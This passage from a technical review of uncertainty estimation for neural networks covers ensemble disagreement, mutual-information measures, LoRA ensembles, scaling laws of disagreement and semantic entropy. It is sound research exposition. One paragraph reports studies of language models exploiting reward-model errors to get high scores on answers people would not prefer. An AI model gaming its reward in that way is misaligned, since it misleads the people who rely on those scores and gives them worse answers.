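Since $-\ln \bar{p} = -\ln p_m + \ln (p_m/\bar{p})$, the right-hand side becomes

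$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln (p(y)/q(y))$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The last term is the ensemble disagreement. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much the uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if we knew which member was chosen. With $M$ members it can't exceed $\ln M$.

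Suppose two networks must choose between 1889, the correct year for the Eiffel Tower, and 1887. The table gives three possible outcomes in nats.

| Probabilities for 1889 / 1887 | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One member 0.99 / 0.01, the other 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Both members 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

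The standard interpretation treats the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. This fits the example of the two networks that are confident in different years, since at least one of them has not learned the correct one.

If both networks give 99% to 1887, the ensemble makes a confident error. Total entropy and disagreement are both close to zero, and adding members doesn't help if they repeat the error. For example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1.

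The two networks at 50% also have no disagreement, so the standard interpretation classes all their uncertainty as aleatoric. But the tower's completion date is on record, and a better model would have learned it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes the general objection that average member entropy also includes uncertainty about anything the members have all failed to learn. Its example is a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, and any number of copies would have no disagreement, even though the context contains information that would reduce the uncertainty.

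Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore divide the members' avoidable loss into a visible part, which averaging their predictions removes, and an invisible part, which remains in the averaged prediction. The invisible part includes the loss from networks too small to represent the true distribution. Zero disagreement is thus evidence that retraining would give the same prediction, but not that the prediction is right.

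### From single labels to text

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) extended the decomposition to models that generate text. At the token level, every member reads the same preceding text and gives a distribution over the vocabulary, so the formula above applies directly. At the sequence level, the sum runs over all possible answers, so researchers must estimate the entropy and the disagreement from a few generated answers.

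There are also two ways to average the members over a sequence. The expectation of products multiplies each member's token probabilities first and then averages the results, while the product of expectations averages the members at every token and then multiplies:

$$p_{\mathrm{EP}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \prod_t p_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad p_{\mathrm{PE}}(y \mid x) = \prod_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

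where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. Suppose one member gives "New" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "York" a probability of 0.9 after it, while another member gives 0.1 to each. The expectation of products gives "New York" a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and the product of expectations gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The results differ because the expectation of products assumes that one member writes the whole answer. Once "New" is on the page, the member that gave it 0.9 is nine times as likely to be the writer, so its prediction for the next token gets nine times the weight. The product of expectations returns to equal weights at every token.

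Only the expectation of products matches the definition of disagreement over whole sequences, but the product of expectations gave slightly better output in Malinin and Gales's tests. They trained ten English-to-German translation models, ten English-to-French models, and six speech recognition models. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random start. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. For German, the average single model scored 28.8, the expectation of products 29.9, and the product of expectations 30.1. On clear speech recordings, the word error rate was 5.6% for single models, 4.5% for the expectation of products, and 4.2% for the product of expectations.

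Sequence-level mutual information is awkward to estimate because it requires answers sampled from each member separately. A cheaper version averages the token-level disagreement along answers that the ensemble has already generated, but it does not converge to the true value however many answers one uses. Malinin and Gales therefore introduced reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the divergence:

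$$\mathrm{RMI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, p_m)$$

This estimate needs samples only from the averaged model, so it requires no extra generation. The ensemble generates an answer as usual, and each member computes its probability for that answer. The estimate is the average log-ratio of the ensemble's probability to each member's, and it converges to the true value.

Reverse mutual information also gives more weight to strong conflict. For the two networks that are confident in opposite years, it is 1.61 nats, compared with 0.637 for ordinary mutual information. If their confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999, it grows to 2.76, while ordinary mutual information rises only to 0.685. Reverse mutual information has no upper limit, because a member can assign almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the ensemble average.

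The ensemble's length-normalised NLL identified poor translations better than disagreement between its models did. Malinin and Gales replaced outputs with reference texts, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly the average quality rose, on a scale where 0% is a random order and 100% a perfect one. On English to German, the NLL scored 45.8%, the best disagreement measure 28.9% and the ensemble's mean token entropy 28.1%. On clear speech, the NLL scored 65.9% and the best disagreement measure 61.0%. The translation scores may be too low for all measures, since BLEU penalises a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

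Disagreement was much more useful for recognising unfamiliar input. The table gives results for the English-to-German ensemble, calculated from the five best translations of each sentence with the product of expectations. AUROC here is the chance that an unusual sentence scores higher than an ordinary English news sentence.

| Unusual input | Total uncertainty (sequence NLL) | Mutual information (token average) | Reverse mutual information |
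|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of read English speech | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| English with the words scrambled | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| German sentences | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 |
| French sentences | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 |

For French and German input, total uncertainty did worse than chance because the ensemble copied the input sentence into its output with high confidence. The members still assigned the copy different probabilities, and the disagreement measures detected this. Switching the averaging method to the expectation of products lowered the AUROC of mutual information on French from 0.652 to 0.234, probably because a member that gives the copied text a low probability soon loses its weight in the average, so its disagreement no longer affects the measure.

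The benefit did not extend to speech recognition. Total uncertainty and reverse mutual information both had AUROCs of about 0.98 on recordings of meetings and above 0.99 on French speech. Malinin and Gales attribute the difference to sentences having many good translations, which makes total uncertainty high even for familiar input, whereas a recording has only one correct transcript.

These were specialised systems, small enough to train ten times. Ou and colleagues list deep ensembles among the methods that require full training and a lot of computation, and note that most later work on large language models used approximations that need less computation. Ensembles of LoRA adapters, for example, train only a small set of added weights for each member.

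### The dispute over mutual information

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the usual argument for interpreting mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Fixing a single hypothesis about the true probabilities removes essentially all epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy that remains must be aleatoric. Since nobody knows the right hypothesis, one averages this entropy over the plausible ones. Subtracting that average from the total entropy leaves the mutual information, which is the epistemic part.

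Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy-based measures but dispute their interpretation. They list properties that an uncertainty measure should have and show that these measures violate several, including the requirement that epistemic uncertainty be highest under complete ignorance.

A learner who has ruled out almost every possibility can get a higher epistemic score, measured by mutual information, than one who knows nothing. Suppose a question has two answers, and let $q$ be the true probability of one of them. A learner who knows nothing might consider every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The total entropy is then 0.693 nats, the average entropy is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.193. If another learner has ruled out everything except $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, and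 considers those two equally plausible, the total entropy and the mutual information are both 0.693.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Learning $q$ would remove all uncertainty about the answer for the learner with two possibilities, but would leave the ignorant learner with 0.5 nats on average. Mutual information correctly measures this reduction in uncertainty, but it is a poor measure of how little the learner knows about $q$, which is what Wimmer and colleagues want from an epistemic measure.

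They also object to the aleatoric estimate. For the ignorant learner, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats, and the average of 0.5 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. Errors in the learner's beliefs about $q$ therefore affect the aleatoric estimate, which is supposed to exclude them. A small ensemble of five or ten members will also systematically miss the less likely hypotheses, which affects the epistemic estimate most.

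They also propose that epistemic uncertainty should not change if all predictions shift by the same amount. If two members give an answer probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their mutual information is 0.020 nats. If both probabilities shift up by 0.4, to 0.8 and 1.0, it rises to 0.075 nats. The variance of the predictions is 0.01 in both cases.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that such requirements are requirements on the loss function. Logarithmic loss leads to mutual information. It penalizes errors near certainty more heavily, so a gap between 0.8 and 1.0 should count for more than one between 0.4 and 0.6. Squared error leads to the variance instead. This answers the objection about shifts, but changing the loss doesn't necessarily remove the objection about ignorance. The variance of $q$ is 0.083 for the ignorant learner and 0.25 for the one with two possibilities, so it ranks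 them in the same order as mutual information.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, locate the problem elsewhere. The disagreement term compares each member with the average, as if the average were the true model. But when two networks are confident in opposite years, the average is 50% for each, a prediction that neither network makes. They propose to compare every member with every other, since any of them could be the true model:

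$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, p_k)$$

This expected pairwise divergence equals the mutual information plus the reverse mutual information, so in the example it is 0.64 + 1.61 = 2.25 nats. Malinin and Gales wrote that only mutual information separates cleanly from total and aleatoric uncertainty, which Schweighofer and colleagues call a mistake. The pairwise divergence and the average member entropy also add up to a total, the average cross-entropy between members (2.31 nats here), though this total differs from the entropy of the average prediction. The objection about ignorance still applies to the pairwise measure, which is 0.5 nats for the learner who knows nothing and infinite for the learner with two possibilities.

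In their tests on ImageNet, the pairwise divergence was better than mutual information at recognising unusual images in seven of eight comparisons. The gains came mostly with approximations that need less compute than a full ensemble. On one set of unusual images, replacing mutual information with the divergence raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.720 with dropout, and from 0.561 to 0.605 with ensembles that vary only the last layer. For ensembles of complete networks, there was almost no difference on that set (0.717 against 0.718), and mutual information was better on the other set (0.890 against 0.880).

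*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, weakens the case for a single best measure. It defines total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model. The true model is unknown, so something has to stand in for it. If a randomly chosen ensemble member makes the prediction and the ensemble average is the stand-in, the result is mutual information. If the average makes the prediction and each member in turn is the stand-in, the result is reverse mutual information. If members fill both roles, the result is the pairwise divergence. The value is guaranteed to be finite only when the average is the stand-in.

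They tested these measures with ensembles of ten image classifiers. When a single network made the predictions, the best measures compared that network with all the members, but when the predictions were the ensemble's average, measures of the average's total uncertainty did best. The differences were small. When accuracy was plotted as the system discarded up to half of the images, the area under the curve was 90.2 with the entropy of the average, 90.1 with mutual information and 89.8 with the pairwise divergence. Someone who uses an ensemble only to check one deployed model should still compare that model's predictions with those of the other members, because the average may be right where the deployed model is wrong.

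An epistemic measure was best at detecting unfamiliar input in only one of 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets, which also contradicts the common view that such measures are best for this task. Epistemic measures had an advantage on familiar images with moderate corruption, and Malinin and Gales found a large one in translation. The familiar data may explain why images and translation differ. If familiar images have clear labels, high entropy of any kind suggests unfamiliar input, whereas a translation model has high entropy on ordinary sentences too.

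Schweighofer and colleagues also used the measures for active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next. On handwritten digits, mutual information was the best epistemic measure, while the pairwise divergence and reverse mutual information were the worst measures overall. The entropy of the average prediction did as well as mutual information. Picking examples at random was better than using any of the measures until the training set reached about 100 images. On a harder set of clothing images, the entropy of the average prediction and the average member entropy did better than every epistemic measure.

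## How much uncertainty a practical ensemble reveals

Training a deep ensemble of five language models costs five times as much as training one. Few developers can pay for several full training runs of a large model, and the finished models also need a lot of storage. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes up 25 GB on disk. Five versions would take up 125 GB.

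Researchers usually build an ensemble from one pretrained model, either by varying only the training that follows or by adding randomness when the model runs. The members share most of their training, so they can also share errors that their disagreement cannot reveal.

### Ensembles on top of one pretrained model

Fine-tuning ordinarily adjusts all the weights of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W^*$ fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

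$$W = W^* + \alpha B A, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the correction, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 8 × (5,000 + 5,000) = 80,000 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 25 million. The added matrices form the LoRA adapter. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is initially zero and the model begins with its pretrained predictions.

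A LoRA ensemble averages the predictions of several adapters trained separately on the same examples. An adapter for LLaMA-13b took up 30 MB, so five of them add only 0.15 GB to the base model. Each adapter needs its own pass through the network, so the ensemble doesn't save computation when it answers a question.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ensembles of five adapters on six sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, school science and academic subjects. The ensembles usually had higher accuracy and lower calibration error than single adapters. Adding more adapters, up to 20, continued to help, but each new one helped less.

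Averaging did not eliminate overconfidence when there were few training examples. The training set for science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, had only 411 questions. The ensemble answered 41% of the test questions correctly, but its average negative log-likelihood was 4.04. Assigning equal probability to each of the four options would score ln 4, or 1.39, so the ensemble's probabilities were much worse than uniform ones even though it chose the right answer more often than chance. A penalty that pulled $B$ strongly towards zero prevented this, but usually reduced accuracy somewhat. Combining the penalty with the ensemble gave the best likelihoods.

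All the adapters start from the same predictions, so their differences come from the random values in $A$ and the order of the training examples. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, either source alone was enough for a useful ensemble, and the order of the examples contributed more. Data order contributed less in pretraining. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, changing both the data order and the initial weights increased disagreement by only about 4% over changing the weights alone.

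Other methods create variation around a single fine-tuned model:

- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units each time the model runs. With five runs, it was only marginally better than a single adapter in the tests by Wang and colleagues, while five separate adapters gave a much larger improvement.
- Bayesian adapters replace a trained adapter with a probability distribution over adapters. Yang and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained values.
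- Activation noise adds random numbers to the model's internal activations while it generates an answer, so that each run behaves like a slightly different model.

These methods need only one training run, but the model variants they produce may make predictions close to the original model's. Fort and colleagues found this for dropout and random weight changes in image classifiers. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) also cite evidence that ensembles approximate the Bayesian posterior better than dropout and Laplace methods do.

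Balabanov and Linander gave LoRA ensembles a Bayesian interpretation. Their prior is a normal distribution centred on the pretrained weights, which amounts to penalizing the size of the LoRA update $BA$ during training. They approximated the posterior with five fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and used the mutual information between them to measure epistemic uncertainty.

On CommonsenseQA, individual members began to overfit after a few passes through the training data. The ensemble overfitted much less, because its members became confident in different answers. On two parts of MMLU, an ensemble of five had no significant advantage over a single model. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, on which the models overfitted before they learned anything that generalised.

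The MMLU results also show a weakness of mutual information, which is low when the ensemble members disagree little, even if they don't know the material. An ensemble fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA got many science and mathematics questions wrong with high entropy but low mutual information. The standard interpretation would class this uncertainty as aleatoric, although every question has a correct answer. A second ensemble, fine-tuned on science and mathematics, had higher mutual information on new questions from those subjects than on questions from other subjects.

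Both LoRA studies used models from 2023 and questions with single-token answers. Neither compared the adapters with separately pretrained models, so neither could measure how much uncertainty the shared pretraining hides.

### Visible and invisible loss

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure uncertainty through the loss, meaning the average negative log-likelihood that a model assigns to the next token of real text. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because most texts can continue in several ways. If $p_x$ is the true distribution of the next token after a context $x$, and $q_x$ is the model's prediction, then

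$$L(q) = E + \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss and the second term is the avoidable loss. For a calibrated model, the avoidable loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains and the model's prediction misses. This makes it a natural measure of epistemic uncertainty. The argument depends on calibration, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 public models by correcting their predictions without access to the context. The corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, although a more flexible correction might have found further miscalibration.

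An ensemble's disagreement accounts for part of the avoidable loss. The clearest way to separate that part is to average the members' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities:

$$q_G(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln q_m(y)\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln q_m(y)\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. If the next token turns out to be $y$, the pooled prediction has a loss of

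$$-\ln q_G(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln q_m(y) + \ln Z$$

The first term on the right is the members' average loss. Pooling therefore lowers the loss by exactly $-\ln Z$, whichever token comes next. This reduction is the geometric spread at that position, and its average over many positions is $\rho$. It is zero when all members make the same prediction. With $\bar{L}$ for the average loss of the members,

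$$\underbrace{\bar{L} - E}_{\text{avoidable}} = \underbrace{\rho}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L(q_G) - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the Eiffel Tower having been completed in 1889, another assigns 0.4, and both assign the remaining probability to 1887. The geometric averages are $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.4} = 0.566$ for 1889 and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.346$ for 1887. Dividing each by their sum, 0.912, gives pooled probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. The spread is $-\ln 0.912$, or 0.092 nats. The irreducible loss is zero because the date is on record. The table compares the true case, in which 1889 is correct, with a hypothetical one in which 1887 is correct.

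| Correct year | Average member loss | Visible part | Invisible part | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.570 | 0.092 | 0.478 | 16% |
| 1887 | 1.060 | 0.092 | 0.968 | 9% |

The visible part is the same in both rows because it depends only on the predictions. The invisible part doubles when the less favoured year is correct, and we can't tell from the disagreement which row applies. Ordinary averaging of the probabilities doesn't separate the two parts in this way, because the reduction in loss depends on which year is correct. It would be 0.059 nats for 1889 and 0.144 nats for 1887.

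The mutual information for the same two predictions is 0.086 nats, close to the spread. The two measures are approximately equal whenever the members' predictions are similar. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer the spread because it is directly part of the loss.

A small ensemble underestimates the spread of a very large one, just as the variance of a small sample around its own mean underestimates the variance of the population. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the spread of an ensemble of $M$ models by $M/(M-1)$, which doubles it for two models and raises it by half for three. The correction is approximate because it assumes that the models are independent draws from one population and that their predictions are close.

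### Disagreement falls slowly as models grow

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how the two parts change with model size, using families in which developers had already trained several comparable models at each size. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi are open research families with repeated training runs that differ in random seed. The researchers also paired models of similar size from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from the same developer, and trained their own small models that predict text one byte at a time. Their main test used 96 passages of web text collected in August 2026 to reduce overlap with the models' training data.

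Both parts of the loss followed approximate power laws in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\rho \approx c N^{-\gamma}, \qquad L(q_G) - E \approx A N^{-\alpha}$$

A larger exponent means a faster decline. The last column extends the fitted curves to a trillion parameters and gives the range of results for different estimates of the irreducible loss.

| Family | Largest size in the fit | Spread exponent γ | Invisible-loss exponent α | Visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
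|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.4 billion | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 14.8 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Byte-level models | 0.2 billion | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

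In every family, the invisible loss declines faster than the spread as models grow, so the visible share increases. For Delphi, a tenfold increase in size lowers the spread by about 37% and the invisible loss by about 53%. The exponents are imprecise. For example, Pythia's spread exponent becomes 0.138 when the fit includes its two smallest sizes. The Qwen pairs may reveal more because their members differ in training data and procedure as well as random seed.

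The measured shares are more reliable than the projections. With the irreducible loss set at 0.334 nats per byte, the avoidable loss of the Delphi ensembles fell from 0.331 to 0.113 nats per byte between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters. Their spread fell from 0.031 to 0.016, so its share of the avoidable loss rose from 9% to 14%. For Pythia, the share rose from 8% at 14 million parameters to 12% at 405 million. Even after the correction for ensemble size, disagreement between separately pretrained models accounted for at most about a seventh of the avoidable loss in these ensembles.

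These percentages depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. It can't be higher than the lowest loss any model has achieved on the same text, which was 0.334 nats per byte for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The best fit to the loss curves put it at 0.317, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues accepted values down to 0.260. If the irreducible loss is 0.260, the Delphi share rises only from 7.6% to 8.7%. If it is zero, the share falls from 4.6% to 3.6%, because the visible part shrinks faster than the total loss.

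The trend reverses in the five public families at irreducible losses between 0.14 and 0.20, well below the accepted range. The growing visible share is therefore plausible, but the range comes from fitting the assumed power laws, and in some cases the growth is slight. The projections to a trillion parameters are also uncertain because a single power law for the whole avoidable loss fitted the data about as well as separate laws for its parts. The single law would eventually put the visible share above 100%, which is impossible. Only larger ensembles can show which curve is right.

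The spread fell quickly on tokens that were easy to predict and slowly on difficult ones, which may explain its slow overall decline. More training data made little difference to the byte-level models once they had seen about 25 bytes per parameter. Additional context also had little effect after an initial drop.

A measure that captures a seventh of the avoidable loss can still show where that loss is high. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the avoidable loss at individual positions in a text, using a stronger model's predictions in place of the true distribution. For the largest ensembles tested in the four public groups, the spread explained 27% to 54% of the variance in this estimate, and one member's entropy explained 10% to 27%. In the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The stronger model also makes errors, so the test cannot detect avoidable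 loss that that model shares with the ensemble.

All of these results concern the next token in ordinary text, not the correctness of answers. The average spread includes disagreement about wording as well as content, so it doesn't measure how well an ensemble would identify wrong answers.

### The cost of shared training

Building an ensemble takes less compute if you train one model partway and then continue training several copies of it separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their byte-level models. Each copy processed the remaining data in a different order and updated all parameters. They compared the spread among these copies with the spread among models trained separately from the beginning.

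If the models share the first $b$ units of a training run of length $T$, the share of the spread that they lose is approximately

$$\text{lost spread} \approx 0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

For models that branch halfway through training, the loss is $0.857 \times 0.5^{0.445}$, or about 63%. The table gives the loss for other branching points.

| Share of training in common | Predicted loss of spread |
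|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 62.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% |

Even a small amount of shared training has a noticeable effect. The experiments covered branching points from 0.5% to 62.5% of the run, so the value for 90% is an extrapolation. The formula must fail near the end of training, because it predicts a loss of 85.7% when the models share the entire run, but such models are identical and have no spread.

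LoRA adapters reduced the spread further. Pairs of adapters trained from the 62.5% point had a quarter to half the spread of full continuations from the same point. By the formula, full continuations keep about 30% of the spread of independent models, so the adapters keep roughly 8% to 15%. If the same reduction applied to an ensemble that reveals 12% of its avoidable loss, adapters would reveal only 1% to 2%. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from very small models to larger ones. Even when their rank was raised to half the width of the network, the adapters had less than half the spread of full continuations.

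Training the members to disagree did not solve the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded disagreement, and the spread increased at every model size. But the individual members became worse, which largely cancelled the benefit for the ensemble. The extra disagreement came mostly from errors that the added term had caused.

Mühlematter and colleagues reported more favourable results for LoRA ensembles in 2026, with good diversity and calibration in classification tasks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this study compared the adapters with fully fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network, not with networks pretrained separately. The results are compatible because adapters can vary about as much as other fine-tuned copies and still fail to reveal the errors that all of them inherit from pretraining. A LoRA ensemble is therefore better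 suited to questions that depend on the fine-tuning data than to facts the model learned, or failed to learn, in pretraining.

Reward models provide a practical test of the same distinction. A reward model predicts how much people will like an answer, and developers train language models to produce answers with high predicted scores. The language model can then exploit errors in the reward model by producing answers that score well but that people would not prefer. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles in which only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Both were better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better. Neither eliminated the exploitation, because all the members of an ensemble sometimes made similar errors.

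### Several models or one larger model

A developer who can afford several models could also spend the money on one larger model. The pooled ensemble has a lower loss only if its spread exceeds the improvement that the larger model offers over the average member. Suppose the choice is between two models of $N$ parameters and one of $2N$, all trained on the same amount of data. If the part of a single model's loss that depends on its size follows the law $aN^{-\alpha}$, the pair is better when

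$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, c N^{-\gamma} > a\,(1 - 2^{-\alpha})\, N^{-\alpha}$$

The factor of one half appears because a pair has half the spread of a very large ensemble. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$, the right side shrinks faster as $N$ grows. The pair must therefore outperform the single model beyond some size, provided both laws continue to hold. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove similar results for larger ensembles and for comparisons in which the single model uses part of the budget for more training data.

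Most of the ensembles measured still had a higher loss than a single larger model. Nine Pythia models with 162 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.627 nats per byte. Single Pythia models with 405 million parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, had an average loss of 0.588, though each had less than a third of the nine models' combined parameters. The gap generally narrowed with model size, and some ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs, where the members disagreed more.

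In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued that a suitable larger network can match an ensemble in both accuracy and uncertainty. They compared four pooled image classifiers with one larger classifier of nearly equal quality, using the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the larger classifier each improved on a single small classifier. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected set.

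For the Brier score, the gain from averaging equals the variance between the members, so the correlation means that the members disagreed most on the images where a larger network would do better. This fits with an invisible loss from limited model size. The ensemble's disagreement doesn't measure the size of that loss, but if the same correlation holds for language models, disagreement can indicate which inputs have more of it.

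Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between ensemble members helps to recognise unfamiliar images. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images overall, but among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Disagreement therefore added almost nothing to the members' own uncertainty for recognising unfamiliar images, and Abe and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it as epistemic uncertainty.

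The language results conflict with this finding. In Malinin and Gales's translation experiments, disagreement detected the copied French and German sentences, while total uncertainty did worse than chance. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, the spread predicted avoidable loss better than entropy did in the larger public models. A likely reason is that familiar text can have high entropy too. The studies also measured different things, since Abe and colleagues looked for unfamiliar inputs and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues for avoidable loss on ordinary text.

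At the sizes Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, a larger model was usually a better use of the same budget than an ensemble. They describe their results as going against those of Abe and colleagues, but their case for ensembles rests on extending the two power laws to larger models. The disagreement is therefore mainly about models larger than those they measured.

Kirsch, in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2025), describes the decline in disagreement as a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models. He suggests this happens because a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each network averages ten independent predictions internally, the variance between networks is a tenth of the variance between the individual predictions. Most of the diversity would then be hidden inside each network.

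Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also find less disagreement in larger models, but they observe that disagreement declines gradually while the avoidable loss falls faster. If disagreement reveals a larger share of the avoidable loss as models grow, a given amount of disagreement indicates less avoidable loss in a larger model than in a smaller one. In the Delphi family, a spread of 0.02 nats per byte would correspond to an avoidable loss of about 0.21 at the smallest size and 0.14 at the largest. If internal averaging hides the diversity, the same disagreement would indicate more uncertainty in the larger model. The Delphi measurements favour the first account for language models of up to about ten billion parameters, though this depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss.

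## Sampling one model repeatedly and grouping answers by meaning

Several answers sampled from one model all come from the same weights, though they resemble the output of an ensemble. Their disagreement reflects how widely the model spreads its probability over answers, but not how much that spread would change with retraining.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, express this difference as an equation. Let $p_w(c \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives an answer with meaning $c$ to the question $x$, and let $\tilde{w}$ stand for other weights that are plausible given the training data. Then

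$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\,\mathrm{CE}(p_w, p_{\tilde{w}})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p_w)}_{\text{spread of this model}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{\tilde{w}})}_{\text{doubt about the model}}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. Repeated sampling estimates only the first term on the right. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model gives 1889, 1887 and 1891 probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so this term is 0.95 nats. If every plausible alternative swapped the probabilities of 1889 and 1887, the second term would be 0.44 nats. If every alternative agreed with the model, it would be zero. The five samples would look the same in both cases.

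Aichberger and colleagues call the first term aleatoric because they treat the model as given. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and attributes the detected errors to a lack of knowledge.

### Votes and consistency checks

The simplest way to use repeated samples is to take a vote. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced one such method, self-consistency, in 2022 to improve accuracy. A model works through a problem several times, and a program returns the most common final answer. That answer's share of the votes can also serve as a confidence score, such as the 0.6 for 1889 in the example. Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but free text needs a rule for deciding which answers match.

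Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT for free text in 2023. It checks whether other sampled responses support or contradict a main response, using word overlap, text similarity or a prompt to a language model. It needs only the text of the responses, and its score applies to the main response alone.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a score for the question as a whole. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning, and the calculation has four steps:

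1. Sample $M$ answers from one model, typically ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group, using an entailment model. If each follows from the other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, either by adding the sequence probabilities of its answers or by counting them.
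4. Take the entropy of the group probabilities:

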